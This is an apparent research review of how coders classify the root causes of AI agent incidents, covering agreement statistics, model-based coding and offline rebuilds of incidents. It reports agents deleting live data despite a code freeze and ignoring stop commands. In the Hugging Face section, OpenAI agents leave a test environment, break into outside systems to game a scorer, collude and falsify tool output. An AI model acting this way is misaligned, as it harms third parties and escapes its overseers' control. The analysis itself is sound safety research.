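Wang, Alam and colleagues kept the Kiro case and rebuilt it, although they cite Amazon's denial. Treating the two cases differently is defensible, because several employees described Kiro's actions and Amazon did not deny the deletion. Still, a codebook should state how much evidence is needed to keep an incident when the organisation involved blames a person. Otherwise, one coder might exclude both cases and another include both.

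The Swedish case should not receive a boundary label until someone establishes that an agent acted. The deletion log would show which account issued the command and whether a person or a program was using it. If an agent did delete the files, the coder would also need to know what limits applied to it, and the brief public account of the investigation does not give those limits either.

### Which disagreements come from facts, and which from rules?

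Only the Swedish case depends almost entirely on a factual question. The broadcaster's full findings could show that it doesn't belong in the catalogue or that it was an ordinary agent incident. The Kiro case depends only partly on facts. The internal postmortem could show whether a second approval was mandatory, but not whether the agent's choice or the misconfigured role should be called the root cause.

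The parties mostly agree about what happened in the other three cases, the Replit, OpenClaw and PocketOS deletions. More detail would improve these records, but coders would still disagree until their codebook specified which limit to classify and where to stop tracing causes.

The choice of stopping rule can change the root cause assigned to all four agent cases, even when the facts stay the same. Suppose a coder accepts the employees' account of Kiro. If the coder traces each case back only to the last decision before the harm, the agent is the cause in all four. If the coder instead stops at the nearest condition outside the model that somebody could have changed, the causes are a shared database, an instruction stored where compaction could remove it, an overly broad role and an overly broad token.

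A simpler scheme can also hide differences between incidents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues use these four cases to illustrate four different failure modes, while the boundary scheme labels three of them "unenforced". Two coders might agree on that label for Replit, OpenClaw and Kiro but still disagree about what to fix, since the remedies include splitting a database, building a working stop control and narrowing a role. The table preserves some of that information by naming the limit next to the label.

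The labels in the table are one reading of the public sources. No second coder labelled the cases independently, so the labels do not measure agreement between coders.

| Incident | Disputed or missing facts | Label and limit | Fact that would change the label | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | How the agent connected to live data | Unenforced: the code freeze | The freeze covered code but not data | Rule: freeze or shared database |
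| OpenClaw, 2026 | Evidence that compaction removed the instruction; why the stop commands failed | Unenforced: suggest deletions only | The user never gave the instruction for this task | Rule: start of the deletions or failure to stop them |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Whether a second approval was compulsory; whether a second event occurred | Unenforced: the intended limits of the role | The role worked as designed and approval was only a custom | Both: the approval is a question of fact, the choice of cause a question of rule |
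| PocketOS, April 2026 | Why the agent chose to delete the volume | Missing: restriction of the token to domains | Railway's system ignored a restriction that Crane had set | Rule: agent, token, storage of the token or backup design |
| Swedish television season | Whether an agent acted; what the human error was | None until an agent's involvement is established | A log showing that an agent issued the command | Facts |

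## How far do coders agree, and what does the score mean?

Several research groups have measured how often coders agree on collections larger than those five incidents, usually by comparing two coders' labels for the same material. Most of the scores are high. But the questions varied widely in difficulty, and some coders were far from independent, so a score of 0.9 in one study can be weaker evidence than 0.7 in another.

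### Correcting for chance

Two coders who assign labels at random will still agree on some incidents, and on most of them if both use one label nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of incidents on which the coders agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance if each coder assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. The denominator, 1 − Pe, is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and kappa is the fraction of that maximum the coders achieved.

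Wang, Alam and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6-luna, relabel the 72 ROGUE-AI incidents that caused harm in the field, without showing it their own labels. Its labels matched theirs in 66 incidents (92%) on whether there was an attacker, and in 55 (76%) on the root cause. Yet kappa was slightly lower for the attacker question (0.68) than for root cause (0.70).

Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement, Pe = (Po − κ) / (1 − κ). For the attacker question this is (0.917 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 74%. For the root cause it is (0.764 − 0.70) / 0.30, or about 21%. The coders' agreement on attackers was therefore 18 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 26. Their agreement on root cause was 55 points above chance, out of a possible 79.

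Chance agreement on attackers is high because 62 of the 72 incidents had no attacker. A coder who answered "no attacker" every time would match 86% of the original labels but have a kappa of zero. The most common root cause, "wrong target", covers only 23 incidents, so a coder who always chose it would match 32%.

The published figures for the attacker question fit only one set of counts, which the table reconstructs.

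| | Relabelled: attacker | Relabelled: no attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: attacker | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Original: no attacker | 4 | 58 | 62 |
| Total | 12 | 60 | 72 |

In most of the 66 matches, both sets of labels record no attacker. At least one set records an attacker in 14 incidents, and the two sets agree on only 8 of those. The disagreement matters little to a researcher estimating what share of field incidents involve an attacker, since the estimate is 14% with one set and 17% with the other. It would matter much more to someone who wanted to collect the attacks and study them.

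Kappa also doesn't show whether the disagreements would change a study's conclusions. On a scale that many researchers use, the 0.70 for root cause counts as "substantial" agreement (0.61 to 0.80). But the coders disagreed on the cause of 17 incidents, and in the original labels "wrong target" leads "unchecked authority" by only 23 incidents to 21. This level of agreement is enough to establish that both causes are common in the catalogue, but not which is more common.

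### Ordered labels, several labels and missing labels

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, which makes little sense for a severity scale. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily. In the quadratic version, the weight is the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3. Researchers add up the weighted disagreements, divide by the total they would expect by chance, and subtract the result from 1. Weighted kappa is of little use for root causes because they have no natural order ("wrong target" is no closer to "fabrication" than to "goal overreach").

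Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible because it allows any number of coders, incidents that only some of them labelled, and several labels on one incident. The formula is α = 1 − Do / De, where Do is the average disagreement between coders on the same incident and De is the average disagreement between labels paired at random. The researcher decides how to measure disagreement. For sets of labels, it could be the share of labels that only one of the two coders used. If one coder marks the payment to the wrong roofer as "tool misuse" and another marks it as "tool misuse" and "privilege abuse", they share one of two labels, so the disagreement is 0.5 rather than 1.

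Researchers who use alpha must be careful about what they treat as missing, because a coder who reads the sources and enters "unknown" has made a judgement, unlike one who never opened the record. Suppose two coders read 100 incidents. Both name a cause for 50 and agree on 45 of those. For another 30, one names a cause and the other enters "unknown". For the last 20, both enter "unknown". If "unknown" counts as missing, raw agreement is 45 of 50, or 90%. If it counts as an answer, the 20 shared "unknown" entries are also agreements, and the figure is 65 of 100, or 65%. The higher figure leaves out all 30 cases in which the coders disagreed about whether the report contained enough evidence.

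Wang, Zhu and colleagues let coders assign any number of 12 failure modes to an incident and calculated a separate kappa for each mode. These scores show which modes are hard to code, but not how often the coders assigned an incident the same set of modes. Suppose two coders agree on each mode in 97% of incidents, which is close to what the published scores imply for the modes that arise while an agent is working. If disagreements on different modes are independent, the coders will assign the same set of modes to only 69% of incidents (0.97 to the power of 12).

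### What the studies measured

Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran the largest test with human coders. Once their codebook was final, the two authors who had developed it each coded the same 139 incidents, a fifth of the collection, from the source reports. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes and was 0.95 for the two bands of autonomy. The two settled their disagreements by discussion and divided the other 556 incidents between them, so for most incidents the published labels are one person's judgment. They had chosen which incidents to include in the same way, with a kappa of 0.85 on 50 candidates.

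Two of these modes, "boundary violation" (which scored 0.89) and "failure goes undetected" (0.80), are close to the boundary labels. The only other modes that scored 0.80 or less were behaviour that drifts over time (0.74) and failures without effective repair (0.79). All three low-scoring modes depend on what happened before or after the main event, which reports often omit, though the pattern is not perfect.

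Wang, Alam and colleagues tested their labels in three ways, the last of which was blind relabelling. First, two models from different vendors, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, separately labelled the incidents on six dimensions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.65 for whether an agent's decision caused the harm to 0.88 for the kind of adversary, with root cause in between. The models disagreed on at least one dimension in 134 incidents, and GPT-5.6-luna supplied a third label so that the majority could decide. In 22 instances all three models gave different answers, and an author made the final choice after another model had applied the codebook's tie-break rules. Finally, an author read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the root cause and the adversary in all of them.

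MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study with two human reviewers and ten incidents. The sample had one incident from each of MIT's seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common. Each reviewer worked alone from the raw reports in the AI Incident Database, followed the instructions the tracker gives its language model, and used no outside knowledge. Their weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for risk level under the EU's AI Act. MIT attributes the disagreement to incomplete reports, differences in the reviewers' experience, and taxonomies that call for judgement.

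The pilot also included the three questions in MIT's causal taxonomy, which cover entity, intent and timing. MIT measured agreement on them by exact matches and found them the easiest for language models. The questions are so broad that even perfect agreement on them would reveal little about root causes.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports the only perfect score. It sorts failures of deployed AI systems into six classes, including infrastructure, integration, and safety and compliance. Bajaj labelled 50 incidents. An engineer at Meta then labelled 20 of them, using only the class definitions and a description of each incident, and matched Bajaj's label every time. Chance agreement was 0.21, which means the labels were spread across several classes.

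Some of those classes describe consequences, however. The engineer noted that two incidents involving made-up legal advice or citations could count as model failures because of how they arose, or as compliance failures because of the legal trouble they caused. Both coders classified them by consequence. That rule is legitimate and they applied it consistently, but their agreement on these incidents was not about the cause. The sample also did not test the "operational" class, which covers missing alerts and failed escalation, because Bajaj found no public incident that belonged only there. A study of agents would need that class to record why nobody noticed a failure in time.

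In an earlier check of the software behind the MIT tracker, Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, compared some of a Claude Sonnet model's severity ratings with those of a human who had read the reports. The ratings differed by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents. Mylius describes the comparisons as preliminary spot checks and attributes some of the larger differences to sparse or inconsistent reports.

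Kumar and colleagues published no agreement score for AIR. A second person checked all 487 records, but Kumar and colleagues did not consider this an independent test because the checker could see the existing labels.

| Study | Coders and material | What they coded | Result | Root cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Two authors of the codebook; 139 incidents | 12 failure modes; two bands of autonomy | κ 0.74–0.93; κ 0.95 | No, how the interaction broke down |
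| Wang, Alam and colleagues, first labels | Two models; 252 incident records | Six dimensions | κ 0.65–0.88 | Yes, as one dimension |
| Wang, Alam and colleagues, author's check | One author; 30 incidents | Root cause; adversary | 30 of 30 on both | Yes |
| Wang, Alam and colleagues, relabelling | One model against the final labels; 72 incidents | Root cause; presence of an attacker | κ 0.70; κ 0.68 | Yes |
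| MIT | Two reviewers; raw reports of 10 incidents | Severity; EU risk level | Weighted κ 0.31; 0.56 | No |
| Bajaj | Author and an outside engineer; 20 descriptions | Six classes of failure | 20 of 20, κ 1.00 | Partly, mixed with consequences |
| Mylius | One model against a human's spot checks | Severity | About 20% of incidents off by 1–2 points | No |
| Kumar and colleagues | Second reviewer who saw the labels; 487 records | Mechanism, causal role, outcome | No score | Not tested |

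Only Wang, Alam and colleagues directly measured agreement on the root causes of agent incidents, and both of their kappas for root cause compare labels produced wholly or largely by language models. None of these studies had two people independently read public reports of agent incidents and name a root cause, so there is no human score to compare with the 0.70.

### What raises a score without improving the labels

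The two coders in the study by Wang, Zhu and colleagues discussed difficult incidents while they revised their codebook, so each would have learned more about how the other judges borderline cases than the codebook contains. Their scores therefore show that two people who know the scheme well can apply it in the same way. A newcomer with only the written definitions might do worse.

The test may also have included incidents that the two authors had already coded several times. They had developed the failure modes on a random subset of 200 incidents from the full collection of 695, which consists of the 139 test incidents and the 556 they divided up. Unless they deliberately kept that subset out of the test, a random draw of 139 would contain about 40 incidents from it.

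Coders also agree more easily when somebody has already selected the facts for them. The models in the ROGUE-AI study received only the labelling guide and the incident's record. If a record of the Replit deletion mentioned the code freeze but not the shared database, two coders would probably both choose "instruction disregard". Two coders who had to find and read the sources themselves might notice different facts and disagree, so a study of how reliably people can classify public reports needs to include that step.

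Bajaj's descriptions may have made the engineer's task easier in the same way. A simple program that Bajaj wrote to classify incidents by certain words in their titles and descriptions matched Bajaj's own labels for 49 of the 50 incidents. Bajaj presents this only as a consistency check, since the word lists were developed on the same incidents. Still, the result suggests that the wording of the descriptions often indicates the class. The engineer also wrote a paper that Bajaj cites, but Bajaj discloses this connection, and it is a smaller concern than the wording.

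Broad categories can also hide disagreement. Wang, Zhu and colleagues achieved their highest kappa, 0.95, for autonomy, which they divided into only two bands. That score implies about three disagreements in 139 incidents. It supports their choice of a coarse scale, but it does not show whether coders could agree on the finer distinctions that matter when designing an approval step.

Merging categories never lowers raw agreement, because it can turn a mismatch into a match but never the reverse. Kappa may still fall, since chance agreement also rises. The attacker question is in effect a very coarse version of the root-cause question. Its raw agreement is 16 points higher, but its kappa is no better.

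Reviewing an existing label is easier than coding a report from scratch, because the reviewer only has to decide whether the label is acceptable, and several labels may be. In the roofing payment case, a reviewer could reasonably accept either "wrong target" or "unenforced limit", whichever they were shown.

Suppose that 70 of 100 incidents have one defensible label and 30 have two. Two independent coders who choose randomly between defensible labels will agree on about 85 incidents. A reviewer who sees the first coder's labels and accepts any defensible one will agree on all 100. Kumar and colleagues were therefore right not to turn their second review into an agreement score. The review could still catch plain errors and omissions, which may be the more useful check for a catalogue that people use to look up cases.

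The author's agreement score of 30 out of 30 in the ROGUE-AI study may have the same weakness. Wang, Alam and colleagues say the author agreed with the final labels, and they mention hiding the labels only for the later test with GPT-5.6-luna. If the author saw the labels, the score is evidence that they are reasonable, but not that the author would have chosen the same ones.

### What ten, twenty or thirty incidents can establish

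A perfect score on a small sample is compatible with a fair amount of disagreement in the rest of the collection. If the author would agree with 88% of all the ROGUE-AI labels, the chance of 30 matches in a row would be 0.88 to the power of 30, or about 2%. This is roughly where the 95% confidence interval ends, so the interval for 30 of 30 extends down to about 88% agreement. For Bajaj's 20 of 20, it extends down to about 83%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.79 at the same level of chance agreement.

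All 30 labels in the author's sample matched, compared with only 76% of root causes in the blind relabelling. At that rate, 30 matches in a row would happen about three times in 10,000, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The difference may be partly because the author's sample came from the whole catalogue, where demonstrated prompt injections are common and probably easy to label, while the relabelling covered only field incidents. If every label outside the field group were certain to match and 76% of those inside it matched, the chance of 30 matches in a row would be about 7%. That is low, but high enough that the easier sample could account for the result even if seeing the labels had no effect.

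The MIT pilot used 10 incidents, so moving one to another category changes an exact-match score by 10 percentage points. If two reviewers agreed on 7 of the 10, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement rate would run from about 35% to 93%, which includes both nearly useless and excellent agreement. MIT therefore treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

The severity score is less solid than its 100 ratings suggest, because they cover ten kinds of harm for each of the same ten incidents. A reviewer who misunderstood one report could get several of its ratings wrong. The score of 0.31 may also be low partly because most incidents involve only a few of the ten kinds of harm, which would leave little room for agreement beyond chance, as in the attacker question. The score doesn't establish that people cannot judge severity from public reports, just as Bajaj's study doesn't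 establish that they classify failures perfectly.

The same problem arises with rare labels in larger samples. Wang, Zhu and colleagues assigned "limited visibility", in which users can't tell what an agent is doing, to 38 of their 695 incidents, so a sample of 139 would contain seven or eight. If each coder found seven and they disagreed on two incidents, kappa would be 0.85, which is the published score for this label. With a third disagreement, it would fall to about 0.79. The score depends almost entirely on a few incidents, even though the coders read 139.

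The two ROGUE-AI scores from the relabelling are also imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.58 to 0.82 for root cause (score 0.70) and 0.43 to 0.93 for the presence of an attacker (score 0.68). The difference between the scores is therefore far too small to show that one question is easier than the other.

### Language models as coders

Language models are attractive as coders because there are so many incidents. A model can apply the same written instructions to thousands of reports, and researchers can rerun it whenever they change a definition. Mylius's software also stores a short justification for each label, which helps people check the label against the report and find where a classification went wrong. The justification may not describe how the model reached its answer, however.

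MIT ran each of eight models three times on the same incidents and counted how often the model repeated its own answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% across the five taxonomies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. These figures don't measure agreement between different models or between a model and a person.

Low self-consistency is a problem because many of the model's labels depend on which run the researchers happened to keep. But a highly self-consistent model can have any level of accuracy, and three runs of it still give only one coder's opinion. A program that answered "the AI system caused it" for every incident would be 100% self-consistent. In the Kiro case, a machine-assigned label names AI as the main cause, although Amazon blames a person. A more consistent model might have produced the same questionable label every time.

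Using models from different vendors is better, since their training differs and they are less likely to make the same mistakes. They may still not be independent, because vendors train them on much of the same public text. In the MIT pilot, four of the eight models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed with the human consensus on EU risk levels less often than chance would predict. MIT suggests that the models had trouble distinguishing the definitions of the risk levels. If several misread a definition in the same way, they could agree well with each other and still be wrong.

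Kappa doesn't show whether coders are making the same mistakes, since it corrects only for random agreement. Suppose two coders each choose the right one of nine causes for 80% of incidents. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other eight causes, they will agree on about 64% of incidents. If they always make the same mistakes, they will agree on every incident and kappa will be perfect, though each is still right only 80% of the time.

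When Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt incidents, they used ordinary code to determine whether harm had occurred, so that a mistake common to every vendor's models could not affect that result. No comparable safeguard is possible for the cause labels, because choosing a root cause from a report requires interpretation.

GPT-5.6-luna, the model that blindly relabelled the 72 field incidents, had also settled the 134 disagreements between the first two coders. For any field incident among those 134, the relabelling may have compared the model with its own earlier decision. The root-cause score of 0.70 therefore reflects both self-consistency and agreement with other coders, and a model that had taken no part in the original labelling might well have scored lower.

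In its pilot, MIT tested whether models classify incidents as well as people do. It first measured how often the two reviewers agreed with each other. The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on one consensus label for each rating, and MIT measured how often each model matched the consensus. On three of the five taxonomies, several models given the original instructions matched the consensus at least as often as the reviewers had initially agreed with each other.

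This comparison favours the models. Suppose two reviewers agree on 60 of 100 ratings and settle the other 40 by discussion, adopting each reviewer's label in 20 cases. Each reviewer's original labels then match the consensus on 80 ratings. A model that matched the consensus on 70 would exceed the 60 on which the reviewers agreed, but it would be less accurate than either reviewer. A fairer test would compare how often the model matches the consensus with how often each reviewer does, or with how often a third person who took no part in the discussion does.

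Better instructions can improve a model's labels considerably. For the EU risk levels, MIT asked Claude Opus 4.6 to study the models' reasoning, especially where their ratings differed from the human consensus, and to propose clarifications to the instructions. After five were added, Opus matched or exceeded the human figure on all five taxonomies. However, MIT tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents the clarifications were based on, so some may fit only those cases. It plans to set aside human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

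Instructions can also make one label depend on another. Mylius's software uses one request to summarise an incident and identify its harms, and another to rate their severity. The second request leaves out the original reports' commentary, which had contributed to wrong ratings, so the severity ratings are less sensitive to how a journalist told the story. But if the first request misses a harm, the second cannot find it, and repeating the second will produce the same omission.

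MIT intends to reclassify the whole AI Incident Database with a new model and revised instructions. This is better than switching models partway through, because a change in the reported causes between two years could then come from the change of coder. But the same incident can have different labels in two editions of the tracker even though nobody has learned anything new about it. Anyone who cites these counts needs to record which model and version of the instructions produced them.

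## How can a cause label be checked against something better than the report?

To find out whether the cause coders agreed on is the true one, researchers need evidence the coders did not have. They can relabel an incident when a company or an outside investigator publishes a fuller record. They can study organisations that classify their own failures from internal logs, to see how well coders agree when few facts are missing. Or they can recreate an incident and test whether removing the supposed cause prevents the harm.

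### Relabelling the Hugging Face incident as facts emerged

The public explanation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face changed twice in six weeks.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous agent system that had reached internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not know which model the agents used or who was running them. It assumed an outside attacker was responsible and reported the event to law enforcement.

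A careful coder could have established only one cause that day, which was flaws in the software that Hugging Face used to process datasets. The company had already fixed them. A rule telling coders to stop at the nearest condition that a named party could have changed would have given the same answer, because Hugging Face was the only party anyone could name. The coder should have entered "unknown" for the reason the agents attacked.

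A less careful coder might have relied on the word "attacker" and chosen "malicious operation", ROGUE-AI's label for agents that do what a malicious owner wants. Wang, Alam and colleagues exclude such cases from the incidents they rebuild, so this label would have removed the break-in from their study.

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, which recorded what the agents had done but not who had launched them or for what task. Only the operator had that information. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned they already had been.

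OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and announced this the next day. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than usual, and had left the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get solutions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

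A coder could now choose "goal overreach", since the agents had gone beyond their task. They would label the boundary "unenforced", because OpenAI had restricted the agents' network access and the restriction had failed.

On 26 August, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers published longer investigations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating on tasks, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting one another's goals. OpenAI also acknowledged its own failures. Its monitors, which check models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, were not running on these tests. One of its teams had noticed related behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not understand its significance.

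Some of these factors have strong support. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on their shared message board, 93% were among these 198. OpenAI also found that adding ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold.

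OpenAI estimates that its monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But this estimate is for the system it was using in August, so the version available in July might have done worse.

The outside investigation changed the explanation of why the agents targeted Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, analysed about 1,300 transcripts (2026). They concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many agents could already produce the correct answers by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers, which OpenAI's version did not do.

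"Goal overreach" fits both explanations, since its definition includes tampering with tests, but the two call for different remedies. If the agents were looking for solutions, keeping the solutions off Hugging Face would have removed their reason to break in. It would have done little good if the agents already had the solutions.

The table lists the labels a careful coder could have assigned at each date.

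| Public record | Cause closest to the agents' decision | Other causes with support | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July: Hugging Face's disclosure | Unknown | Flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing | Who ran the agents, and for what purpose |
| 21 July: OpenAI's attribution | Goal overreach | Reduced safeguards; network limits that failed | Why the agents went so far |
| 26 August: the two investigations | Goal overreach | Impossible tasks; contact between agents; no monitoring; poor handling of warnings | How training contributed |

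The August reports didn't produce agreement on a main cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised the missed warnings, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasised the response. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI's account supports all of these descriptions, so a coder would need a rule for choosing among them rather than more facts.

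More facts would help answer the question about training. OpenAI says that one training run reinforced complex cheating, which "may have contributed" to the agents' behaviour. The outside researchers did not examine this. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues add that their remit also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, and that they did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

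The researchers' own evidence has weaknesses too. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the researchers say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded output from their tools, apparently as small experiments. The researchers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and they later found errors in its work.

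A fuller investigation would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and test whether the planned remedies address it. The Decoder reports that METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months. Until someone completes one, a coder who attributes the incident to training should mark the cause as "potential".

Researchers could recode other incidents in stages, with different coders for each version of the record. The labels in the table benefit from hindsight, because anyone who knows that OpenAI ran the agents will find it easy to enter "unknown" for 16 July. Coders would also need to note whether a label changed because of a new fact or because they chose differently among causes that were already known. Even then, the results would mostly describe serious incidents, since minor ones rarely receive a second investigation.

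### Coding from a company's internal files

If coders disagree mainly because public reports lack facts, they should agree more often when they can read internal files. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classifies 156 serious incidents at a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. These were mostly technical faults such as crashes and timeouts, not harmful decisions by agents. The researchers had incident records, postmortems and runtime logs, and checked their data with engineers.

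Five engineers each labelled about 31 of the 156 incidents, choosing from four causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. Thirty-one of the incidents were then independently labelled a second time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). About 60% of all incidents were engine failures and 20% were infrastructure failures, so chance agreement would be a little over 40%. A kappa of 0.89 therefore implies about two disagreements among the 31 incidents.

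The score is well above the 0.70 for root causes in ROGUE-AI's blind relabelling, but the fuller records may not be the reason. Microsoft's coders had only four broad categories, and two of the coders had tried out a draft of the rules on about a fifth of the incidents. They also didn't have to make the hardest decision, which cause to choose when an incident had several, because the rules required the one that came first in the incident summary.

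Coding the first cause mentioned in a summary raises agreement, because two readers will usually find the same one. But it leaves the choice of cause to whoever wrote the summary. Suppose an engineer writes that requests timed out and adds two sentences later that a server had failed. Both coders would enter "inference engine", the category that includes timeouts. They would agree, but they would have coded a symptom of the server failure, which belongs under "infrastructure".

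The internal files contained facts that public reports usually omit, such as how the company learned of its incidents. Ranganathan and colleagues found that automatic monitoring had detected about 74% of the incidents.

Complete evidence doesn't guarantee agreement, however. The experts in the study by In and colleagues often disagreed despite having full logs, but they had no rule for what counted as a correct strategy, whereas Microsoft's engineers had a rule for almost everything. The two studies differ too much to compare precisely, but they suggest that clear rules matter at least as much as full records.

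Researchers could separate the effect of the public reports from the effect of the codebook by giving one group of coders the reports and another group the internal files for the same incidents, with both groups using the same codebook. If the coders with the internal files still disagreed with each other, the cause would probably be the codebook's categories or rules.

### Rebuilding an incident with and without the hazard

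Outsiders rarely see a company's internal files, but they can test whether the cause named in a public report could produce the harm. ROGUE-AI does this by rebuilding the incident offline in two versions. The incident version contains the hazard named as the cause. The control differs only in lacking that hazard, so it still includes whatever made the harmful action attractive.

Wang, Alam and colleagues run the same AI model several times in each version and compare how often it causes harm. They define the effect of the hazard as:

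τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here h is the harm, H is the hazard and ¬H is its absence. The term "do" means the researchers set the condition themselves instead of observing it. If a model causes harm in 40% of sessions with the hazard and 1% without it, τ is the difference, 39 percentage points. The researchers treat a report as correct for a given model if τ is above zero.

The Replit rebuild tests whether the shared database caused the deletion. The agent's instructions declare a code freeze, and a user then reports that the search function in a demo application is broken. The application's tests share a database with the live site and recreate one of its tables whenever they run. If the agent fixes the search and runs the tests to check its work, it wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database, so the same steps do no damage.

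Across the five models, agents wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. Results varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in its six main sessions or in 60 repeats, so its estimated τ is zero. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also caused no harm when they ran inside the commercial coding products Codex CLI and Claude Code, where they asked for permission because of the freeze.

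Before testing any model, Wang, Alam and colleagues run simple scripts through both versions. A reckless script must cause the harm in the incident version and be unable to cause it in the control. Other code checks that the two versions differ only in the hazard. After each session, code inspects the files, payments or messages to determine whether harm occurred.

A rebuild is also cheap, at about $3.28 per replication for collecting a report, building the two versions and testing five models. By comparison, Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of computing credits in six days at OpenAI.

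### How often the harm recurred

Wang, Alam and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents. In the main runs, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. The table gives the outcomes for individual replications.

| Outcome in the main runs | Replications | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 32 (30%) | Harm was more frequent with the hazard, by more than chance would easily explain |
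| Suggestive | 23 (21%) | Some harm occurred with the hazard, but the difference could be chance |
| Not reproduced | 51 (47%) | No session with the hazard caused harm |
| No control | 2 (2%) | Harm occurred, but no control session existed for comparison |

The evidence for a "supported" label can be much stronger than the evidence for a "suggestive" one. If 7 of 15 incident sessions and none of 15 control sessions caused harm, a difference that large would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. If only one incident session caused harm, the difference would arise by chance half the time. The researchers also correct for testing many replications at once, which makes the standard for "supported" stricter.

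A replication that produces no harm doesn't show that harm is impossible. Fifteen harmless sessions are compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 20%, and 30 with a rate of up to about 11%.

ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications, including 39 of the 51 that initially failed. In 23 of those 39, an older or weaker model caused the harm without any change to the setting. The other 16 reproduced the harm after changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the first version lacked.

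A replication counts as "reproduced" after a single harmful session, so the 89% includes reports whose stated cause lacks good statistical support. In the main runs, 30% of reports had that support. Some later results were much stronger than the one-session minimum. In five of the revised replications, GPT-4.1-mini caused harm in at least half of its incident sessions and in none of 100 control sessions.

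Neither percentage applies to public reports in general, because Wang, Alam and colleagues gave priority to incidents with the most detailed sources. An incident described only in a brief news item would be harder to replicate. Seven of the 12 replications that never worked involved destructive actions or cloud systems, including a version of the Kiro incident. Reports of these incidents described the harmful command but little of what led up to it, so the failed Kiro replication doesn't show whether Amazon or its employees were right.

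The method also has its own reliability problem, because someone has to interpret the report before building the test. To measure this, Wang, Alam and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents from their records without seeing the first versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm at almost the same rate in both sets, in 11 of 30 incident sessions in the new versions and 11 of 33 in the originals. But the two sets agreed on whether the harm recurred for only 6 of the 11 incidents, about as often as two coin tosses would match.

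With so few incidents, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 79%. Chance could also explain some of the mismatches, since each version ran only about three times. Two identical versions, each with a one-in-three chance of harm per session, would produce different results 42% of the time after three sessions each. But when GPT-5.6-luna repeated 15 replications 30 times each, most produced harm either almost always or never, which makes differences between the builds a more likely explanation.

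Small details of a setting seem to matter a great deal. Differences between individual replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, compared with 18% for root causes and 2% for models. Two incidents with the same root-cause label can therefore carry very different risks. An average harm rate across many replications is more trustworthy than the result for any one report.

### Does a rebuild test the original cause?

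A successful replication shows that a hazard can produce the harm in the models tested. It doesn't establish that the hazard caused the harm in the original event, because reports seldom give the model's version, its instructions or the conversation before the harmful step, and a different cause might have produced the same result.

Wang, Alam and colleagues try to keep their rebuilds close to the evidence by linking each element to a sentence in the report or its primary sources. They fill gaps with neutral defaults, which they mark. Builders may not add a rule, a prohibition, pressure or a hint, since any of these could change the agent's decision. A model from another company then reviews the result.

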